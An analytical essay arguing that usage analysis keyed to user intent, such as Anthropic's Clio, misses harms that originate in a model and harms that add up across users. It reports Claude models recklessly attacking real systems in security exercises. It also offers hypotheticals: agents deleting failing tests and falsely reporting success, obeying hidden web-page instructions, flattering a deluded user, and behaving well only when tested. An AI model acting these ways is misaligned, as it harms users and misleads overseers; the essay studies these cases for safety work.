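# AI risks that analysis of user intent cannot detect: misaligned models and harms that add up across users

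## How developers analyse usage and infer what users intend

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of how people use their models and study them for signs of harm. They mostly look for misuse, meaning the use of an AI system by a person who intends harm or knowingly breaks the rules. Some hazards involve no such person. A model may act harmfully on its own while its user only wants a working program, and habits that do almost no damage in one conversation may, across millions of people, change how a society writes and makes decisions. Whether usage records can reveal these hazards depends on what developers look for and how they analyse the records.

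### Transcripts, agents and classifiers

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation with a model. Many models also work as agents, using tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent may search the web, edit a file, run some code, read the error message and try again, and the transcript includes all of these actions. It may also include the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that developers train many models to write out before they commit to an answer. The chain of thought can give some evidence of why a model did something, as well as what it did.

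Developers' most familiar tool for policing use is the safety classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that reads a message or conversation and estimates whether it falls into a forbidden category. Depending on the result, the developer may block the reply or take action against the account. A classifier can detect only what its designers built it to detect, and tests before release are similarly limited to the dangers testers have thought of.

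Usage analysis, the study of records of how people use a deployed system, is meant to fill that gap. Reading the records by hand is impractical because users send millions of messages a day, many of them private and some distressing. Developers therefore use language models to read them.

### From transcripts to clusters

In December 2024, Anthropic published a detailed account of such a tool in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude, the company's own model, reads a sample of conversations and reports only general patterns to human analysts. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, according to a note now on the announcement that accompanied the paper (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024). The basic method has stayed the same.

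Clio first extracts attributes, called facets, from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small model reads the transcript and answers a fixed question about it in a sentence or two. For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked for a social media caption for a video on why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarised this as a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.

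A second program converts each of these sentences into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that locate it as a point in space, with sentences of similar meaning close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because an abuser who knew them could work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

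A larger model then names and briefly describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. The request for a caption ended up in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

A run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. The model looks at neighbouring clusters, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to a parent, using chain-of-thought reasoning in a "scratchpad" first. The captions went under general social media content, which went under digital marketing. Analysts can explore the result as a map or a tree and colour it by another facet, such as language or how often the model refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

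Clio protects privacy at several stages. It prompts the model to leave out names and other identifying details, and it discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. At the end, a model grades every cluster description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes those that reveal private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw transcripts, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

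Those rates are measured, not mathematically guaranteed. *Urania* (2025), which proposes a formally private alternative, describes Clio's protection as heuristic because it depends on the properties of the language model it uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is an outside attempt to extract private information from Clio's output. The filters also limit safety work, since they remove patterns confined to a handful of accounts along with the details that might identify those accounts.

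### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole Clio pipeline on artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. They listed 20 broad categories, had Claude divide these into narrower ones, and had it generate 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 broad categories, and it assigned each cluster to the one that fitted best. It recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

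On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material, which made the test data worse, and partly to overlapping categories. Results on real traffic were similar to those of the main test. Staff checked 200 conversations by hand and judged that Clio had summarised 96% correctly. Its most common mistake was to leave out some requests from long conversations that covered several topics.

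These figures are good, but they measure only whether Clio can identify what a conversation is about. Artificial transcripts written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones. A tool may also correctly classify a conversation as debugging without detecting anything odd in how the model did the debugging.

### From a cluster to a ban

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use such keywords to rank higher in search results, and asking for them is not improper. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the repetition across accounts stood out.

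Anthropic took no automatic action on Clio's output, so a cluster alone was not grounds for a ban. A few staff authorised to read flagged conversations reviewed the cluster and then investigated the accounts. They concluded that the accounts were an automated network using the free version of Claude to generate spam, and removed them. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it can detect such a network even when the wording varies too much for a search for identical text to find it.

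The case shows that usage analysis can find a harm that is invisible in any single conversation, which is some reason for optimism about harms that add up across users. But the spam had an operator, and once the investigators found the operator's purpose, they understood why so many accounts were making similar requests and knew what to do. Millions of unconnected people asking for similar help also form a cluster, but there is no operator to ban.

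Developers publish the more serious cases in misuse reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators detect suspicious activity, study what the actor was doing, identify the actor where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) applies this process to operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from fraud to weapons development. In one operation, an Iranian actor used free accounts across 16 one-person organisations to build malware and a phishing portal. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the actor split the project into small web-development tasks that each looked harmless.

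Evidence of intent sometimes comes from outside the transcripts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such reports are organised around who the actors were, what they wanted and how the company stopped them, so a harm without an actor has no obvious place in them.

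### Scoring conversations for concern

Clio can also score conversations for potential harm. For a random sample of 500,000 conversations from late 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate "how concerning or potentially harmful" each one was, from 1 (entirely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

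That is fairly strong agreement, though it leaves about half of the variation between clusters unexplained, and averaging within clusters hides disagreements about single conversations. The researchers were mainly interested in clusters where the two measures disagreed. Clusters with high concern scores and few flags pointed to conversations the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. Clusters with low concern scores and many flags pointed to false alarms, including flags on people who wanted help with their CVs and on Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

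The agreement is weaker evidence about harms that start with the model. The prompt's examples of its five levels run from a friendly chat about books, through heated political debate and possible self-harm, to explicit threats of violence. All of them concern the subject of the conversation or the user's state of mind, and none mentions an assistant that deceived its user or acted without permission. A model that applied the scale might still give such a conversation a high score, but the published checks do not test for this. Staff ratings of 200 conversations correlated well with Claude's (0.84), but those conversations were also either ordinary or already flagged as potentially harmful.

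### Which conversations the analysis covers

The results Anthropic published in 2024 came only from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, its consumer chat service. They excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who used Claude through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Many companies that build agents on Claude use the API, so the results mostly described people chatting.

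Anthropic's safety teams use a different version of Clio. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that results from safety runs can be traced to individual accounts, which is impossible in research runs, and that only a few staff may see them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety runs also omit the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they include some API traffic. They still exclude some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prohibit data retention.

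Safety staff sometimes analyse usage without first suspecting users of anything. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so, to look for problems that nobody had predicted. The company used the results to refine its safeguards and to act against accounts that had broken its rules. It did not publish the clusters of conversations that Clio produced, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned Claude's own conduct.

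### The question put to each transcript

User intent enters the analysis at the first step. Clio's standard question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the prompt supplies the opening words of the answer so that every summary begins with what the user requested. The embedding, the clusters and the hierarchy all derive from that sentence. It can also include some of the model's behaviour. One of the prompt's sample answers mentions that the assistant refused, and another that it needed several attempts. But anything the sentence omits has no effect on which cluster the conversation joins. This is intent-based analysis, which sorts conversations by what the user is trying to achieve, and Tamkin and colleagues list the inability to establish true intent among its limits.

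OpenAI's research on ChatGPT takes the same approach with a fixed set of labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages by topic and by whether the user was asking for information or advice, wanted a task done, or was just expressing something. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing in a study of 1.5 million conversations. In the guide to its public data, OpenAI describes this classification as an "intent label". The classifier assigns it to the user's last message, using the earlier messages as context but not ChatGPT's reply to that last message.

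That design suits economists who want to know what people use ChatGPT for, but it would be a poor way to find misbehaviour by the model. The choice of data limits it further. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the series with messages up to September 2026, leaves out enterprise use and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which covers the data up to December 2025, states that the sample omits deleted conversations and conversations of users the company had banned.

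The same tools can also be used to study the model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each analyse about 250,000 conversations using their own questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives examples of what researchers can ask, including two questions about the model: whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point and how often Claude corrects itself. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Oxford group related Claude's behaviour to how people felt, and found that refusals and disagreement from Claude tended to go together with pushback from users. Researchers have also used Clio to look for conversations that may weaken people's own judgement.

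Coverage has also widened slightly. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although the pilot still excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. It is less clear whether the answers are reliable. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the originals. A model required to name a fault in every conversation will name one, however trivial. The 94% accuracy figure does not show that these answers are reliable, because Anthropic validated the tool in 2024 only on questions about topic, and warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about how the model behaved.

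## Harm that begins with the model and harm that adds up across users

Analysts have to decide what counts as a fault in a model's conduct before they can look for one. The same harm can have several causes, which need very different remedies. Suppose an employee of a small firm asks an AI agent to tidy a database, and the agent deletes the firm's customer records. The employee may have wanted the records gone. The agent may have misread an ambiguous instruction, or obeyed a command that an outsider had planted in one of the files. Or it may have worked out that deleting the records was the quickest way to get rid of an error message, recognised that nobody at the firm would want this, and done it anyway.

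If the employee wanted the records gone, the employee misused the agent. If the agent misread the instruction, it made an honest error because it lacked the skill or information to do better. If a third party planted the command, that party attacked by using both the employee and the agent. Only the agent's readiness to delete records knowingly is a model-originated hazard, meaning a possible harm that comes from the model's own conduct rather than a user's harmful aim.

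An aggregate hazard is a possible harm that arises from many uses together, though each use may be harmless or nearly so. It can occur without any fault in the model or any intent to cause harm. For example, if thousands of firms let the same agent design their databases and it gives them all the same sensible layout, a newly discovered weakness in that layout exposes every firm.

A harm can be both model-originated and aggregate, because the first term describes where the harm starts and the second describes how it grows large enough to matter. For example, the harm from a model with a slight tendency to flatter people fits both descriptions if many millions of people use the model.

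### Anthropic's definition of misalignment

The distinction between a model's honest errors and its misconduct depends on the concept of misalignment. Anthropic defined the term in its August 2026 Risk Report, part of a series assessing the dangers of its current models. The report also raised the company's estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition and examines it at length.

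Under this definition, misalignment is a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". The computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave).

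The definition applies to computations, not whole models, so a model can be misaligned in one conversation and behave well in the next. A model that schemes within a single forward pass (the run through its network that produces the next piece of text) counts as misaligned even if the text looks benign. Honest mistakes and gaps in ability or information do not count as misalignment.

The reasonable person in the definition is hypothetical, and Anthropic concedes that the tools needed for full understanding may not exist yet. The definition therefore specifies what misalignment is without providing a way to detect it. That is acceptable for a definition, but it means that every judgment about an actual transcript is an inference from what the model did and wrote.

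Anthropic also distinguishes between types of misalignment. Misalignment is coherent if the model consistently pursues a goal that its developers reject. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably expose it, and context-dependent if it appears only under narrow conditions. It can emerge naturally, or someone can cause it deliberately, for instance by poisoning the training data. These distinctions matter for sabotage, which is misaligned action that undermines the work, oversight or decisions of the people a model serves. Sabotage that occurs only in rare circumstances is harder to catch.

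Mowshowitz likes the definition but wants to make two changes. The minor one is that "constitution" should also cover other developers' specifications. The more substantial one is to count only computations that the reasonable person finds unjustified on reflection, because a model may sometimes have good reason to break a rule, and in some situations every available option breaks one. With that second change, misalignment can be defined more simply as, roughly, model behaviour, or the computation behind it, that conflicts with what the model's developers and users would accept if they fully understood it.

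According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised the problem that an AI could create a misaligned system by being sloppy when it launches subagents or trains a new model, without itself computing anything objectionable. The definition classes the sloppiness as incompetence and only its result as misalignment. That is consistent, but anyone who watched only for misaligned computations would miss the sloppiness that led to the misaligned system.

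Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Good test results would then be poor evidence of good behaviour outside tests. He also complains that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm when recent incidents involved mostly incidental harm. This complaint seems to apply more to the company's choice of scenarios than to the definition, which covers harm whether or not the model intended it.

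### Four hard cases

An agent can take a harmful shortcut on a benign task even when it has no goal beyond the one it received. For example, if a programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, it might delete the test. Whether the deletion is misaligned depends on what the agent believed, since the action is the same either way. It is misaligned if the agent recognised that the programmer wanted working code, and an honest error if the agent had reason to think the test was obsolete.

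In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the internet open. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' chains of thought kept referring to the internet as simulated. It later revised this assessment, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

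Anthropic changed its mind after reading the chains of thought more closely, analysing the models' internal activity and running resampling experiments. In these experiments, researchers restart a model partway through a transcript, edit the evidence in front of it and see whether it acts differently. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and treats both as misalignment, though it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

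Claude Opus 4.7 was harder to judge. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still judged it reckless because it had almost never questioned the assumption. The comparison suggests a rough test for whether an error is honest. An honest error should disappear once the model has the right information, so an error looks less honest the more evidence it takes to stop the model.

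**Hidden instructions in a web page.** A traveller asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains text, invisible to human readers, that tells the agent to forward the traveller's emails. The harmful aim is a third party's, not the user's. If the agent obeys because it cannot distinguish text on a page from its user's request, it lacks an ability, and the hazard is a third-party attack. An agent that recognises the text as a stranger's and obeys it anyway might leave nearly the same transcript, but it meets Anthropic's definition, so the hazard is also model-originated.

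Attackers can also corrupt a model earlier, through its training data. The resulting computation is misaligned whenever it runs, even though a person caused it. Mowshowitz points out that the line between engineered and ordinary training data is blurred, since much of the internet consists of attempts to influence people, and now models too. He would call material "engineered" only if it was designed specifically to corrupt the model.

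Users can invite flattery that harms them. Suppose a man thinks he has found secret messages in car number plates. He asks a chatbot to be supportive and stop raising doubts, and it tells him he has a rare gift. He is delighted, and his delusion deepens. This is not misuse, because he neither aims at harm nor knowingly breaks a rule. But his request does not by itself clear the model, because the standard is a reasonable person with full understanding, which he lacks. If the conversation gives the model good evidence of a delusion and it keeps agreeing, its conduct is misaligned. If the exchange reads like research for a novel, its answer is probably a mistake rather than misalignment.

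One objection is that this lets an outsider's judgement override what an adult asked for, and reasonable people disagree about how much comfort is too much. The words "clearly objectionable" leave some room for that disagreement by excluding mild cases. But mild flattery may still matter if enough people receive it, which would make it an aggregate hazard.

A malicious user can exploit a misaligned model. For example, a fraudster might discover that a model invents missing receipts to complete expense reports, and use it to fake a set of accounts. The harm comes from both misuse and the model itself, since removing either the fraudster's aim or the model's flaw would have prevented it.

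That counterfactual test fails when either cause would have been enough alone, because removing just one changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as a cause. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers this problem using two people whose acts would each have killed the same victim. He attributes the harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which here is the user and the model together. A developer that records the case only as misuse and bans the account has dealt with the user but not the model, and the next customer with an incomplete expense report will encounter the same flaw.

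### Older ways of sorting AI risks

For years before Anthropic wrote its definition, researchers had sorted AI risks by source, commonly into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Both focus on a single agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

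Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, the trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, which helped the war spread. Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

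The Uber crash is an accident with structural causes, so the accident and structural perspectives overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the same point, and warns that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes would have unclear boundaries. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

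Hazards that begin with the model have usually been called "accidents", but the word fits poorly when a model identifies an objection to what it is doing and continues anyway. Hazards that add up across users fit the structural perspective better, because stopping any one user would make almost no difference.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms by who is accountable. They ask up to five yes-or-no questions about a technology's creators: whether a unified group is primarily accountable for it, whether they expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they act for a state. The answers lead to six types of harm: diffusion of responsibility, impacts bigger than expected, impacts worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. Only the last two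 involve an intention to harm.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of diffused responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and no one in particular had caused it. AI agents may make such cases more common. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, and describes how agents that create further agents can produce chains of responsibility in which no one is ultimately responsible.

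The questions cover every possible case, but Critch and Russell admit that this does not make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. Their classification is useful for finding whom to regulate, but less so for isolating misalignment, which has no branch of its own. A misaligned model falls under "bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or "wilful indifference", depending on what its makers foresaw, alongside well-behaved products that turned out badly.

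*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis describes an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis describes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control to AI a little at a time.

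Accumulative risk overlaps only partly with aggregate hazard. Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights, and many of its episodes are plain misuse, such as cybercrime and engineered pathogens. Its harm builds as different kinds of disruption interact across the economy, politics and the military, whereas an aggregate hazard is the total harm from many similar uses, most of them innocent. That total may be serious without coming close to ending civilisation. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to locate the critical threshold, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that a society was approaching it.

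### Three kinds of aggregate hazard

Harms can add up across users in three different ways, and evidence about one is often no use for another.

Some harms that add up across users are severe but rare, and become common only because there are so many cases. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are a hundred reactors with ten thousand such components each, the engineers run the risk a million times a day. The chance of at least one catastrophe on the first day is about 63%. Similarly, a chatbot that goes badly wrong in only one conversation per million would do so about a hundred times a day if it had a hundred million conversations daily. Each of those failures harms a particular person and is recorded in a particular transcript, provided the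 transcript is kept.

Other hazards consist of tiny effects on many people. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, small amounts of which slowly damage mental health, although no consumer can perceive the lead in any one meal. In another of Parfit's examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour, and if most people drive, everyone is late every day. An AI system that made each user very slightly less inclined to check a source would be a hazard of this kind. It would affect each user, but the effect might be too small to measure.

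The remaining kind of harm exists only in how people affect one another. Critch and Russell observe that a bot gives good advice when it persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded. The quality of the advice depends on how many others received it. They conclude that an AI system should be sensitive to scale and generally act more cautiously the more copies of it are running.

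Another fictional example is a chatbot that helps people with stress. It does well in a six-month trial, and then more than half of all people in their twenties start using it. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing the stress. Ordinarily, the thought of leaving a job or a course would pass. But the bot has given the same advice to their friends, and when several friends are considering the same step, each finds it easier to take. Whole groups quit together. The trial could not have predicted this, because it had not recruited groups of friends.

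Homogenization, a fall in the differences between people's ideas, wording or decisions, is relational in the same way. An essay can be too similar only to another essay, so the similarity is between pairs, and a million users form about 500 billion pairs. To estimate total harm from rare failures, an analyst can multiply the number of uses by the chance of harm and its severity. For tiny effects, the analyst can, at least in principle, multiply the number of people by the average effect. Relational harms have no fixed amount per person to multiply, because the effect of one more user depends on what all the others are doing.

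### The harmless torturers

Moral philosophers have long asked whether tiny effects can add up to a serious wrong, and Parfit's treatment of the question is the best known. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any single turn makes, but is in severe pain after all thousand. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

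Parfit thinks each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. The torturers could argue that an effect nobody can notice is not a harm. Parfit tests that idea on a kinder example, in which a thousand people each have a pint of water to share among a thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. Each additional pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint more, which is too little to notice once he has had a tenth of a pint.

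If pain cannot get better or worse unnoticeably, then each man's thirst is at least as bad after 101 pints as after 100, at least as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on. If "at least as bad as" also carries over from step to step, his thirst is at least as bad after a full pint as after a tenth of one. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions is false. Parfit rejects the first and accepts that pain can change by amounts too small to notice. Anyone who instead denies that "at least as bad as" carries over has to admit that acts can together make pain worse although none of them does so alone. On either view, people cannot defend an act by saying that nobody could notice its effect.

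Parfit is less sure about a single torturer who acts alone and presses the button once, when the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes. He is inclined to call this wrong but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what groups do together. He recommends asking whether an act is one of a set of acts that will together harm other people.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that one should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable, including the claim that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice.

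Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to explain the wrong without appealing to groups. He begins with a factory owner whose poisonous waste kills a girl downstream. A theory that judges acts by their consequences can easily explain why this is wrong, because the girl would have lived without the waste. Kagan argues that the torturers' case is more similar than it looks. If a victim reports mild pain at the start and agony at the end, the report must change at some point, and each torturer has some chance of being the one who changes it. Each press therefore has an expected harm, much as a vote has an expected benefit even if it almost certainly will not decide the election.

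The philosopher Julia Nefsky denies that there must be such a trigger. In a passage that Vance (2025) quotes, she describes cases in which the boundaries between outcomes are vague, so that no step from *n* − 1 acts to *n* makes the difference. Vance accepts the odd result that no single torturer causes any harm. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* gives the individual's contribution more weight. It asks whether one could justifiably kill a person to stop them inflicting a tiny harm on each of many people, and suggests that in some cases such a person does seem liable to be killed.

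If Kagan is right, each use of a product that is harmful in aggregate has some expected harm, however small, which an analyst could in principle estimate and add up across uses. If Nefsky is right, there may be no such figure for a single use, though the total harm is just as real. An analyst can measure the total directly without settling the dispute.

Parfit's principle does not condemn ordinary users of AI. It blames the members of a group only if each knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will act the same way. The torturers know what they are doing, but a student who asks a chatbot to polish an essay does not know how a hundred million similar requests will affect the language, because nobody knows that yet.

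A developer, by contrast, supplies the same model to everyone and can study the combined effects. It is more like a torturer in Parfit's Bad Old Days, who made all thousand turns of the switch himself. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a developer's product, unlike Parfit's machines, also does people good. But a developer that knew its product was doing widespread harm could hardly excuse itself by saying that each conversation made no noticeable difference.

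### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose reached a related conclusion from medicine. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), he separated the question of why a particular person falls ill from that of why a population has a given rate of illness. Doctors naturally concentrate on patients at high risk, but a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. UMass Boston's *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary* refers to this claim as Rose's theorem.

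Suppose that using a chatbot adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of some serious harm for each of one million ordinary users, and a 1 in 100 risk for each of 1,000 especially vulnerable users. There would be 100 additional cases among the ordinary users and 10 among the vulnerable ones. The added risk is 100 times higher for a vulnerable user, but there are 1,000 times as many ordinary users, so a developer that protected only the vulnerable group would fail to prevent 100 of the 110 cases.

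Which group has more cases depends on the numbers. If the added risk for ordinary users were 1 in 100,000, each group would have 10 cases, and at any lower risk the vulnerable group would have more. Having more cases also does not automatically give a group priority. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, helping one vulnerable user prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as helping one ordinary user, which favours what Rose calls the high-risk approach when help is expensive. His alternative, the population approach, tries to lower everyone's risk. It suits a developer unusually well because a change to the model reaches every user at once, but any drawbacks of the change also affect the 9,999 in 10,000 ordinary users who would have been fine without it.

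Rose also argues that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, studies that compare individuals within that population will fail to detect it. They will find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. His example is soft drinking water, which researchers suspected of contributing to deaths from heart disease. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, so comparing sick Scots with healthy Scots would have been futile. The association appeared only when researchers included regions with harder water. The correlation between water hardness and these deaths was then −0.67.

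The users of a single chatbot are in much the same position as the Scots. If the model flatters all of them to a similar degree, a comparison between users who came to harm and users who did not may show that the harmed users were lonelier or younger, and so suggest that loneliness or youth was the problem. Comparing heavy and light users helps a little because their exposure differs, but they are likely to differ in many other ways too. To see the effect of the flattery, researchers would need to compare these users with people who use a different model or none, or compare the same people before and after the developer changes the model.

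## Why information about user intent does not reveal these harms

Users of a chatbot that flatters them and users of one that tells them the truth may ask for exactly the same things. An analyst who saw only what people wanted from the two chatbots could not tell which was which. The general argument against relying on user intent has three premises:

1. Intent-based analysis gives each conversation a label that depends on what the user is trying to achieve.
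2. For model-originated and aggregate hazards, users' aims have the same distribution (the same share of users with each aim) whether or not the hazard is present.
3. A measure that has the same distribution in both cases carries no information about which case holds.

If all three premises are true, the labels cannot reveal the hazard. The last premise is mathematical, but the first two are factual claims about software and people, and both are only partly true.

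### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose 1,000 programmers use a coding agent one day. Of these, 600 want a bug fixed, 300 want a new feature and 100 want an explanation of some code. In one case, the agent does all the work honestly. In another, it cannot find the cause of 50 of the bugs, so it deletes the failing tests and reports success.

The intent label counts are 600, 300 and 100 in both worlds, so an analyst who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely should still think so after seeing the labels. The analyst could tell the worlds apart by checking which files the agent changed, but not by labelling intent more accurately or for a million more programmers.

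Information theory makes this precise. Let *W* stand for which world is the real one, *A* for the aims of all the users in the sample, and *L* for the labels. The mutual information between *W* and *A* is

*I*(*W*; *A*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *A*)

Here *H*(*W*) is the entropy of *W*, which measures how uncertain the analyst is about *W* before learning *A*, and *H*(*W* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If the two worlds are equally likely, *H*(*W*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates the idea with playing cards. Someone guessing a card's suit starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning the card's colour halves that uncertainty, but learning its number does not reduce it, because number and suit are independent. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities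 are independent.

The data-processing inequality then gives

*I*(*W*; *L*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *A*)

provided that *L* depends on *W* only through *A*. In words, no processing of the aims can produce information about the world that the aims did not already contain. If users' aims are the same in both worlds, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too.

The analyst gets the same total information about *W* from learning *A* and *L* in either order, so *I*(*W*; *A*) + *I*(*W*; *L* | *A*) = *I*(*W*; *L*) + *I*(*W*; *A* | *L*), where the bar means "given that the analyst already knows". Someone who knows the aims learns nothing more about the world from labels based on them, so *I*(*W*; *L* | *A*) is zero. Since *I*(*W*; *A* | *L*) cannot be negative, *I*(*W*; *L*) cannot be larger than *I*(*W*; *A*).

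Chodrow proves this for labels that follow a fixed rule. The result also holds for Clio's summariser, which is partly random and can produce different sentences from the same transcript. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* covers random processing and gives a stronger limit for noisy labels. A single yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability *δ*, whatever the true answer, keeps at most (1 − 2*δ*)² of the information in that answer, or 64% if the label is wrong one time in ten.

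The aims have to match across the whole sample, including any patterns between conversations. In the spam network that Clio found, for example, only the repetition across accounts was unusual.

### Labels that include the model's replies

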